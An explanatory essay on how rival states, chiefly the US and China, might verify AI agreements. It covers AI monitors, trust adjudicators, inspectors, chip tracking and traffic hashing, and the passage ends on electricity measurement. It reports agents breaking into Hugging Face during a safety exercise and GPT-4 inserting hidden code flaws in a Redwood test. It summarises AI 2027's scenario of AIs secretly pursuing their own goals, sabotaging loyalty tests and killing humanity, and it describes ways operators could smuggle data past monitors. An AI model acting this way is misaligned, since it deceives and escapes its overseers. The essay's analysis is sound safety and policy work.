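# Using AI to Police AI Between States That Do Not Trust Each Other

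## What it would mean for AI to police AI between rival states

AI policing of AI is a proposed method for holding countries to limits on artificial intelligence. Two governments agree on things that neither will do with AI, and AI systems then look for violations by monitoring other AI systems' inputs, outputs and actions. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, which are competing to lead in AI and both worry about what it could do in the wrong hands or without human direction.

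Arms control has long faced the problem that a government willing to give up a dangerous technology if its rival does too may still press ahead because it doubts the rival's word. Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. One proposal is to have AI do the judging.

### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examined a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accepted the premises on which some Americans have urged such a race, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argued that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a motive to attack the other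 side's data centers before the project is finished. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if its builders lost control. If they kept control, they would hold more power at home than a democracy could check. Katzke and Futerman concluded that a government weighing these dangers should prefer that both sides hold back, and should race only if it expects the other to.

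Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which racing is a state's better choice only if its rival also races. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table below illustrates the trust dilemma with made-up numbers. Higher is better, and State A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
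| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best to restrain if it is sure that B will restrain (4 against 3), and to race if it is sure that B will race (2 against 0). If A is unsure and puts the probability that B restrains at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will still both race if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to restrain.

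Now add verification. Suppose each side has an even chance of discovering a secret race early enough to start its own and catch up. Half the time, then, cheating leads back to the 2, 2 of an open race, and the averages in the two lopsided cells change:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The victim of cheating loses less and the cheat gains less. Restraint is now the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to show restraint too. In general, if *d* is the chance of timely discovery and *p* is the probability A assigns to B's restraint, restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 2(1 − *d*)/(3 − *d*). At *d* = 0.9, that threshold is about one in ten. A run of clean inspections would also give each side reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

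The word "timely" is important. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, observed that a regime provides information but no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after the model exists and somebody has copied it. Such a late discovery does not change the numbers in the table.

The other weak point is the payoff of 3 for being alone in front. Suppose a government values that position at 5, more than mutual restraint, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. Verification can still help, because with an even chance of discovery, cheating on a restrained rival averages 3.5, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. But this assumes that the rival can catch up once it knows. If the lead is durable, discovery changes little, and Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, concedes that a leader who expects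 a durable lead has no incentive to take part in monitoring. In his view, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Katzke and Futerman would reply that such a leader is overlooking the risk of war and of losing control. The case for any monitor, AI or human, therefore depends on what governments believe about winning, which monitoring cannot resolve.

### Watching development and watching use

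An agreement could restrict AI development, meaning research and, above all, the training runs in which many specialised chips work together to produce a new model. In Daley's test case, the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and would forbid undeclared ones. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence pointed to a breach. In arrangements like this, the *operator* runs the inspected data center, the *verifier* is the rival party that checks it, and a *workload* is any job that runs on the chips, whether training a model or answering users' requests.

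Much of the evidence about development is physical. A big cluster needs chips, power, cooling and networking, and is hard to hide completely. Katzke and Futerman went further, arguing that a superintelligence project would stand out clearly from civilian AI and from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. Daley is less confident, because one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Katzke and Futerman are picturing a dedicated state project, while Daley is picturing a shared industrial installation. An agreement that had to begin with the data centers of existing companies would face the problem Daley describes.

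An agreement could also restrict the use of finished systems. It might forbid certain cyberattacks, assistance with biological weapons, or the release of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that enter computers without permission. Here, misuse means the use of an AI system for a prohibited end, whether a person directs it or the system acts on its own. A verifier learns almost nothing about misuse from chips and electricity, since a model can work on a pathogen or a tax return with the same hardware. Somebody has to read the content, and there is a great deal of it. An AI monitor could do this reading. It is an AI system that reads the inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions of another AI system and flags what breaks a rule. It could also read the code and logs of a training run, but verifiers have other sources of evidence about training.

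The line between development and use is blurry. In an interview with the US broadcaster VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished possible accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during a safety exercise, so the developer's own testing harmed an outsider. Daley also notes that models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by spending more computation on each answer. A regime that counted only training runs would miss these gains.

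### AI as object, instrument and means of evasion

Nuclear arms control used seismographs to detect bomb tests, but in an AI agreement, Daley points out, AI is the technology being limited, a tool for monitoring it and a source of better evasion. Automated analysis of satellite images, sensor readings and usage records can reveal a forbidden training run without putting an inspector inside the building. Progress in AI will improve that analysis, but it will also help states get around the limit, and Daley insists on distinguishing the ways they could do so. If a state hides a cluster, inspectors have to detect it. If a run is spread over several firms or countries, someone has to add the pieces together and establish whose they are. More efficient algorithms are harder still to deal with, because they allow a run below the agreed threshold to produce a model that the threshold was meant to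 prevent.

Daley's central claim is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose the chips in a data center issue attestations, which are signed statements from the hardware about what software it is running. Even in aggregate, these could expose how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and records of outages could expose how reliable a country's computing base is. A capable AI system could combine this information with data on power consumption, hiring and publications to estimate a rival's development schedule. It could do so years later, from stored data, with better models than anyone had when the parties signed. The inspected state therefore hands over less. The problem then worsens with each round, as the other side, now less certain, asks for more access and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to raise the standard of proof.

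Daley's argument draws on the history of nuclear verification, and no AI agreement exists to test it. He also built it around records of chip use. A monitor that read the content of a rival's AI traffic would see far more than those records show, so if he is right about the difficulty of monitoring training, monitoring use should be harder.

### How a monitor can be wrong

Daley's historical example provides useful terms for describing errors. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They were arguing about inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake.

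The *detection rate* of a monitor is the share of real violations that it flags. In 1963, this meant the share of secret nuclear tests that the instruments would have identified as tests. An evader tries to lower this rate. Setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity muffles the signal, for example, though the two camps in the American debate disagreed for years over how practical that was. The *false alarm rate* is the share of permitted activity that the monitor wrongly flags. For the seismologists, this meant the share of earthquakes mistaken for bombs. Designers can usually raise the detection rate by setting the monitor to flag weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms.

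People often overlook the *base rate*, which is how common violations are in everything the monitor checks, but it matters a lot. A seismic monitor, for example, picks up constant tremors and very few bomb tests. When violations are that rare, even a monitor that hardly ever misclassifies an innocent event may produce mostly false alarms, because it checks so many innocent events. AI traffic likewise contains enormous numbers of ordinary requests and, one hopes, very few attempts to build a weapon. Between rivals, a false alarm does more than waste time. It can push two states that are both keeping their word out of the top left cell of the payoff table and into a race.

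Deciding which rates are good enough takes political judgment as well as measurement. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which argues that measurements narrow the range of reasonable answers and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In the test ban talks, neither of the proposed numbers of annual inspections, three and seven, came from seismologists. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. Negotiators on AI would have to settle comparable questions, such as how large an undeclared training run the regime must catch, how reliably and how soon.

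### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the meeting stalled and concludes that both delegations should pair senior officials with real technical experts. The governments may also have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side took a national-security approach to the earlier talks, under the National Security Council and the State Department, while China appeared to treat them more as a way to support the wider relationship. After the US national security advisor visited China later in 2024, both governments indicated that a second round was likely, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In January 2026, Zhao Hai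 of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was still calling for the official dialogue to be revived.

The revival came with President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, after which Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (*China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November". The Chinese State Council announced the same dialogue and channel, but called the technology AI and put the next exchange in November. Neither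 passage sets any limits.

Trump told reporters at the time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A player who values a lone lead above mutual restraint would reason in much the same way, so the remark is some evidence that the trust dilemma does not describe how Washington saw things that autumn.

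The tone had changed somewhat by November. On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, carried by Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not published its own account when CNA analysed the meeting in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so the American view of the meeting has to come from what US officials said afterwards. On November 20 Trump told reporters that "President Xi and I agree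 that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

No agreement that the two governments have made public provides for monitoring. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that in late November neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance with the understanding on military AI. The rivalry had also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to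 the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. MacCarthy and Schonander advised the two governments not to attempt an arms-control deal and to keep to a modest exchange of technical practice.

People who think states will eventually need more than talk disagree about what else would work. Some, including former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, think only AI can police AI, because human inspectors are too slow and too few, and a rival would suspect them of spying. Others would rely mainly on human inspectors and physical evidence from chips and data centers, and give AI monitors a supporting role at most. Still others think that a determined state or a capable enough AI system would get past any monitor, and that governments should not depend on one for their security.

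## The case that only AI can police AI

Craig Mundie developed his plan for AI to police AI during a year of conversations with the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. Friedman presented the plan in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* in September 2025 as the basis for an arms control regime between the two countries.

Friedman and Mundie begin with trade. Friedman expects AI to end up in watches, cars, pacemakers and most other products, collecting data and sending it to distant servers. US officials already distrust TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, for that reason, and he thinks every product will eventually raise the same suspicion. He jokes that America will end up selling China only soybeans and buying only soy sauce in return. Mundie told Starling Insights, a publication on risk management, that a country is on a path to isolation if its only response to technology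 it distrusts is to ban it. The two men also worry about criminals and terrorists with powerful AI, and about AI systems that cause harm without anyone directing them to.

### The Mundie-Friedman proposal

Mundie's first principle is "Only AI can regulate AI." He thinks AI is spreading too fast and changing too unpredictably for human oversight to keep up.

His second principle is that every AI-enabled system the participating countries build should contain a "trust adjudicator". This separate layer of software would check each action before the system carried it out, whether a person had requested it or the system had chosen it. The adjudicator would first compare the action with written law. Both countries already outlaw theft, murder and fraud, and neither would have to adopt the other's legal code. Where no law applied, the adjudicator would turn to *doxa*, an ancient Greek term for beliefs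 a community shares even if they are unwritten, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life.

The third principle concerns diplomacy. Mundie wants the United States and China to set up three working groups, in the spirit of the US-Soviet nuclear talks. One would work out how to apply the adjudicator across different models and platforms, and another would draft the laws. The third, a diplomatic group, would bring in other countries and find ways to protect members from those that stayed out. Any country that wanted to trade with the members or connect to their AI would have to comply.

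Mundie believes that software can learn *doxa* from stories. About six months before the column appeared, he and some colleagues trained a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 200 fables from two countries to give it some basic moral reasoning. He described the experiment as small but promising. Friedman reported no other results, and he didn't name the countries or the model, or explain how anyone measured its moral reasoning. It would be useful to know whether separate models, each trained on only one country's fables, reach the same verdicts on new cases. If not, the two countries share less *doxa* than the adjudicator needs.

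The adjudicator also differs from a monitor that verifies an arms control agreement. It blocks forbidden actions inside a product, and Friedman doesn't describe it as reporting anything to the other government. That would help an importer worried about a car or a pacemaker much more than a government worried about its rival's secret projects. A Chinese company that wants American customers has a reason to install the adjudicator, but the Chinese army and the Pentagon don't have that reason because neither is trying to sell its AI to the other country.

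### A request to a smart hip

Friedman's example is an artificial hip, made in China, whose AI learns from the wearer's movements and adjusts to them. He would refuse one unless both countries had agreed to build common ethical rules into such devices. Suppose they have, and an American who works at a naval base receives the hip. The manufacturer's server in China then requests six months of movement and location records from it. Suppose also that US law forbids exporting such records, while Chinese law requires the manufacturer to collect them to investigate faults.

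The adjudicator in the hip intercepts the request and looks for a law that applies. Friedman describes this step in two ways. In one passage, AI obeys the rules of its host country, wherever its developer is. The hip is in the United States, so the adjudicator applies US law and blocks the upload. In another, each nation's basic laws form the first filter. If that means both sets of laws, the adjudicator has no lawful option, because uploading the records breaks US law and withholding them breaks Chinese law.

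The host-country rule looks like the better choice, but it also has a problem. The server presumably contains an adjudicator too, which would approve the request because the server's host country is China. Two copies of the same software would then reach opposite answers while applying the same rule correctly. The American answer would prevail while the records were still in the hip, but the Chinese answer would prevail if an earlier version of the software had already uploaded them.

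*Doxa* can also conflict. Suppose the hip's software finds signs of a neurological disease in the patient's walk, and no law covers the situation. Honesty is a reason to tell him. But he may have asked his doctors not to give him that kind of news, and the golden rule might be a reason to stay silent. Both countries could endorse both norms and still rank them differently.

People would have to settle these questions before the hip left the factory. Mundie's legal working group would presumably write the rule for conflicts, engineers would turn it into code, and somebody would control the updates. Friedman does not name a court or other body that the patient, the manufacturer or either government could appeal to. The adjudicator could apply a decision in milliseconds, but the two governments would still need the usual time to negotiate it.

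Blocking an action can also do harm. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) mentions drivers' complaints about automatic emergency brakes that stop the car for no reason and endanger the vehicles behind. An adjudicator that wrongly stopped the hip from adjusting mid-stride could make the patient fall.

### A narrower request in 2026

Friedman's ideas have changed over time. In March 2025, he wanted AI systems to "police themselves" in line with human and machine well-being (*Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI*, Oman Observer, 2025). He proposed the independent adjudicator that September. In May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, he published *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026), which mentions neither the adjudicator nor the working groups.

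The new column was about cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that both companies limited who could use them. Mundie argued that the United States and China had long deterred each other from the worst cyberattacks because each could cut the other's power. Small groups using the new models could now threaten both countries. He wanted the two governments to control who gets these systems and build defenses together, "if only on this narrow issue". Friedman added that they would need help from seven American and Chinese AI companies.

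This request requires less trust than the adjudicator did. Each government would mainly have to control its own companies, and neither would have to let the other's software into its products. Each would still depend on the other's diligence, since an attacker could use either country's models. But the plan offers nothing to a government that fears its rival more than it fears terrorists. It also seems to have interested few people. NonZero Newsletter, which also favours cooperation, observed that after Anthropic's powerful Mythos model appeared, calls for cooperation came mainly from "old timers" such as Friedman, while younger foreign-policy specialists seemed uninterested.

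### Does it have to be AI?

Mundie's first principle could be right even if nobody ever builds an adjudicator. Friedman supports it with remarks about speed, scale and unpredictability. To apply to two states that distrust each other, the argument also needs something about spying. Written out in full, it might go like this:

1. AI systems act too fast for people to review each action before it takes effect.
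2. AI systems do too much for people to read it all, even afterwards.
3. States will not let a rival's people read what their AI systems do.
4. An AI monitor could read everything and report only the violations.
5. So only AI can police AI between rival states.

Premises 1 and 2 are about speed and scale, and they apply just as well inside a single company that trusts its staff. Premise 3 is about distrust, and it would apply even if AI were slow and hardly anyone used it. Premise 4 is supposed to solve both the problem of speed and scale and the problem of distrust.

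The first premise is true of some violations. Nobody can approve every move of a drone swarm, and an agent that breaks into a computer may finish before anyone opens the log. But a large training run takes weeks or months, and a person who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work. In those cases, a reviewer who saw the evidence a day late might still be able to intervene. Where speed matters, the response has to be automatic, but it needn't involve AI. Etzioni and Etzioni compared their oversight systems to a household circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects.

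To test the second premise, suppose a data center receives 100 million requests a day, and a person can judge one a minute for eight hours. Reading them all would take more than 200,000 people, but a sample would be enough to find a common violation. If one request in a thousand belonged to a forbidden program, ten people could read 4,800 randomly chosen requests in a day and have about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one. But if only ten requests in the whole day were forbidden, the same readers would have about one chance in 2,000 of seeing any. The premise is therefore strongest for violations that are rare and serious, such as a few requests for help with a weapon.

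Premise 3 is plausible, since requests to an AI system may contain trade secrets or military plans. But it is too strong, because hostile governments have sometimes been willing to admit a few foreign inspectors, as Khrushchev was in 1963. A bigger difficulty is that a government that won't let a rival's officer read its traffic has no reason to let the rival's program read it, unless it can control what the program sends back. Software does have the advantage that an operator could erase its memory and limit its output to a yes or a no, whereas an inspector can't forget what he has read. That only helps if the operator can confine the program and the verifier can be sure that the operator hasn't altered it.

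The fourth premise has the least support. It holds only if the monitor can recognize violations, neither side has tampered with it, and an alarm is enough without the evidence behind it. If the monitor flags a violation and the accused government denies it, the other government will want to see the evidence, which it may not see under premise 3. Either the accused government then lets a rival's people read that material, or the accuser has to act on an alarm it can't check.

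Even if the first three premises are true, they only show that people can't do the job alone, not that AI can. "Only a surgeon could save him" may be true even if no surgeon can, and Friedman concedes that the task may be impossible because AI may already be getting too good at eluding ethical controls. People and AI could also share the work. If an AI monitor passed on one request in every 100,000, three people employed by the inspected country could read the thousand that remained each day. The rival would have to trust those three people, but the job would no longer require 200,000.

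### AI guardians

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Amitai Etzioni, a professor of international affairs, made a more cautious version of the argument. They observed that some AI systems keep learning after release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines. A self-driving car, for instance, might notice that human drivers speed and start doing the same. They thought no human could follow such changes in real time, so the car should carry an AI monitor. Other "AI guardians" would investigate accidents, audit a hospital's treatment decisions, or warn a military contractor's clients if the contractor kept ignoring weaknesses in its computer security.

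This is a good argument against relying on a single inspection, since a smart hip that passes inspection at customs may behave differently after a year of learning. But the Etzionis claimed less than Mundie does. They wanted AI to provide oversight "at least in part", with the people who build and use the systems having the final say over every guardian, including an off switch. In *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI* (2016), they added that society should divide power among several guardians that could check one another.

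They were thinking of oversight within a society, where courts and regulators can deal with a dishonest manufacturer. Between rival states, the people who build and use the AI are the ones under suspicion. An off switch is also a problem, whichever state controls it. The inspected state can turn off the monitor before it cheats, and the verifier may be able to disable part of its rival's computing.

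### Advice that both sides could believe

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, discussed a different use of AI, which is to give advice that both parties to a negotiation could believe. An American model's conclusion that a treaty was fair to China would do little to persuade the Chinese government. But if people of every country and political party trained their own models to predict events accurately, and all the models gave the same answer, each government would have a good reason to accept it. Shulman compared this to geology, where scientists of different religions have come to the same conclusions about when the dinosaurs lived.

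Shulman expects this to be fairly easy once the science of AI is in the textbooks and anyone can train a good model. It is harder earlier, when one country is well ahead. The country behind can't properly assess the leader's AI, and the leader may refuse to hand over a copy because its lead gives it bargaining power. A copy might also contain hidden behavior. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that both sides could examine the training data and repeat the training themselves. Shulman thought this too optimistic, since people have planted deliberate flaws in open source software that anyone could read, but he agreed that more records would give a cheater more chances to make a mistake.

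Checking an argument can be easier than coming up with it, and Shulman's proposal for this period relies on that. The leader's AI would have to support its claims with evidence, and the other country would use its own weaker AI to cross-examine it. The two countries would agree on strict rules, such as registering predictions in advance and recording experiments on video. Ideally, a powerful AI would succeed under these rules when it told the truth and fail when it lied. He cited an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to slip hidden flaws into computer code while the researchers tested ways to get correct code without the flaws. They made some progress but did not stop every flaw.

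An arms control agreement might require the operator's AI to show the verifier's AI that a given workload was permitted. The verifier would then have less need to search through its rival's traffic, and it wouldn't have to trust its rival's AI. But this can work only for workloads the verifier knows about, and it is much harder to show that there are no others.

### The treaty AI in AI 2027

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. In both of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new one, called Consensus-1, and the two countries replace the old systems with it.

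The scenario explains why such an AI might appeal to rivals. If engineers could reliably make a superintelligence follow a set of instructions, they could make it follow a treaty. The two countries would gradually replace their existing systems, each watching the other. If one country broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight both its rival and the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that now obeyed the treaty. Once the treaty AI ran most of a country's computers, it would also search for hidden data centers there. According to the scenario, this would remove the need for goodwill, but nobody can build such an AI today, and monitoring the replacement would still be tricky.

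The deal goes wrong in both endings of AI 2027. In the "race" ending, the two countries make the deal in 2029, when both of their AI systems are secretly pursuing goals of their own. Consensus-1 is a genuine compromise between those goals, but it ignores human interests, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI is loyal to the people who control it, but in July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. The two systems write an attractive treaty for the public, and Consensus-1 enforces both this treaty and their private bargain. Two years later, the Chinese AI helps bring down the Chinese government.

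Consensus-1 works as its designers intended in both endings. The governments can confirm that each side has installed it, but they left the design to AI systems whose loyalty they couldn't check. In the second ending, American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably disloyal and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models run the tests, and the AI passes. The Americans reply that the AI may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security at China's data centers, and the talks make no progress.

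The story points to a weakness in Shulman's proposal, though a story can't show how likely any of this is. In it, China has weaker AI systems that it trusts examine a stronger one that it doesn't, much as Shulman recommends, and gets the wrong answer. Cross-examination can work only if the stronger AI can't interfere with the weaker ones.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. They recommend a different plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it has the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI would improve itself faster and faster. Superintelligence then arrives only in 2040, so the two countries would have to reach and verify their deal without its help.

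## The case for human inspectors and hardware evidence

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI down before anyone had built an AI that both of them trusted, they would need evidence from other sources. Some researchers think human inspectors and physical measurements could supply enough. Inspectors would work inside the rival's laboratories, and engineers would count chips, record data traffic and measure electric current. AI might still help with the search, but neither government would have to accept an AI's opinion on whether the other had cheated.

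### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary from August, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American inspectors would work in Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors in American ones. They could read but not change a company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would also walk through data centers, examine the hardware and question employees. The commentary argues that companies could arrange this quickly because most of the records already exist. By its account, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and routinely log the jobs that run on their chips.

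With this much access, inspectors could enforce rules that nobody could check from outside. Suppose the agreement forbids AI systems to design better AI systems by themselves. Inspectors would first check which of the jobs using the most chips were research into more capable models. They could limit how long agents work without a person involved and track how much computation a company uses to run its own models internally. They could also make sure only people start training runs and approve releases.

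The agreement might also restrict post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. Inspectors could see which skills the training data was meant to teach, test the model before and after training, and block its release if it had improved too much. Training that made a model safer, or better at a narrow medical task, could stay legal. That exemption would probably cause the most arguments, because inspectors would have to decide whether a project that made a model both safer and more capable counted as safety work.

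The obvious objection to inspectors is that each country would be inviting spies into its most valuable companies. The paper accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that a rival can get them anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems. A foreign government can also bribe an employee or break into the network. If one country raced ahead, its methods would soon leak and help the other catch up.

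This argument shows that secrecy is imperfect, but it doesn't show that inspection would give away little more. A spy gets some of the secrets, late and at some risk, while an inspector who can read the code gets nearly all of them at once. The paper notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads in each other's military bases for more than two decades. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, while reading a laboratory's code and logs may well reveal how to build the model.

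The paper mentions AI as a tool for inspectors only briefly. Inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person. This role is important because a large laboratory produces far more records than any team could read, so nobody is likely to see what the AI misses. The choice of AI also matters, since the company's own agents are among the things being inspected.

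*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Whole-lab inspection would get closer by keeping inspectors on site, but that takes even more labour. An inspector in a known laboratory also learns little about undeclared ones.

### Counting the chips

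To find undeclared projects, the two governments could count AI chips, which few companies can make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and a secret factory for such chips isn't feasible at present.

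The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had also matched just 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, though it had looked only for large sites.

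Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They may miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings. As algorithms improve, a forbidden project will need fewer chips and could fit into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an agreement do. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones would still work at smaller scales, although more actors could cheat and enforcement would cost more.

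Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommended tracking chips over hunting for secret data centers, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a group of small data centers can do the work of a large one. In their plan, inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The two sides would have fewer untraced chips to look for if they began sooner.

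### Declaring, fingerprinting and rerunning

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it needs to know what they are doing. The operator would first declare each job it ran, including the model, code and data used and the number of chips. The next step, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is to compare the declared chip-hours with the total available. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator declares jobs that used 6.9 million. That leaves 300,000 chip-hours, so a forbidden training run that needed two million can't have taken place there that month. But this works only if the declarations are true, so the verifier needs a record that the operator can't rewrite and a way to test the declarations against it.

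The record could consist of *hashes*. A hash is a short string of characters, calculated from a file, that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A verifier that holds the hashes of yesterday's traffic learns nothing about its contents, but the operator can no longer pass off a more innocent version as the original.

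Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data center that answers customers' requests. It would sit on every cable between the chips and the outside world. Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring what leaves a site. For about two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile.

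The hard part is building a device that both sides can trust. Each would suspect that a chip supplied by the other had a hidden flaw, and no known test can rule that out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed a device in which each side can check the other's components. The operator could try to smuggle out the results of a secret job by encoding them in the arbitrary numbers that internet packets contain, such as the one that starts the count in a new connection. The device replaces these with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the device combines them, so neither can choose the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.

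Then it calculates the hashes and sends them to the verifier along an optical fibre. The operator needs to know that the verifier isn't receiving anything else. A splitter with no electronics sends the operator a copy of the light signal in the fibre, and the operator can calculate the hashes itself and compare them with the copy. Each side therefore trusts its own equipment and the physics of the splitter.

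Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator takes the original request, the model and the settings to a sealed facility, where computers run the job again. If the new output produces the same hash, the operator described that job truthfully. Both sides check what leaves the facility, which could be as little as a signed "yes" or "no".

In practice, the outputs may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can use them to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that the operator could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, an operator with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than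 three days. This worst case assumes that the data center runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every output. Some developers have already made their models' outputs exactly repeatable, and wider use of their methods would shrink this leak.

A device at the exits can't detect a secret job whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues say the verifier would need other sensors near the chips to detect such a job, and physical monitoring to make sure there was no second way out, such as a hidden radio. Rerunning also suits some workloads better than others. Repeating one chatbot answer takes little time, but in a training run thousands of chips depend on each other's results, and the operator might have to hand over the whole data center to repeat even a short stretch.

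The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues write that it needs empirical validation. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built equipment that rewrites traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of the device in a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot in which the company is putting network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and testing whether it can recompute their work.

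### Measuring electricity

A verifier could also measure the electricity supplied to the chips, which would reveal some of their activity even if no data left the building. The sensors are simple, and the operator's software cannot control them. Two studies from late 2026 tested how much these measurements could reveal.

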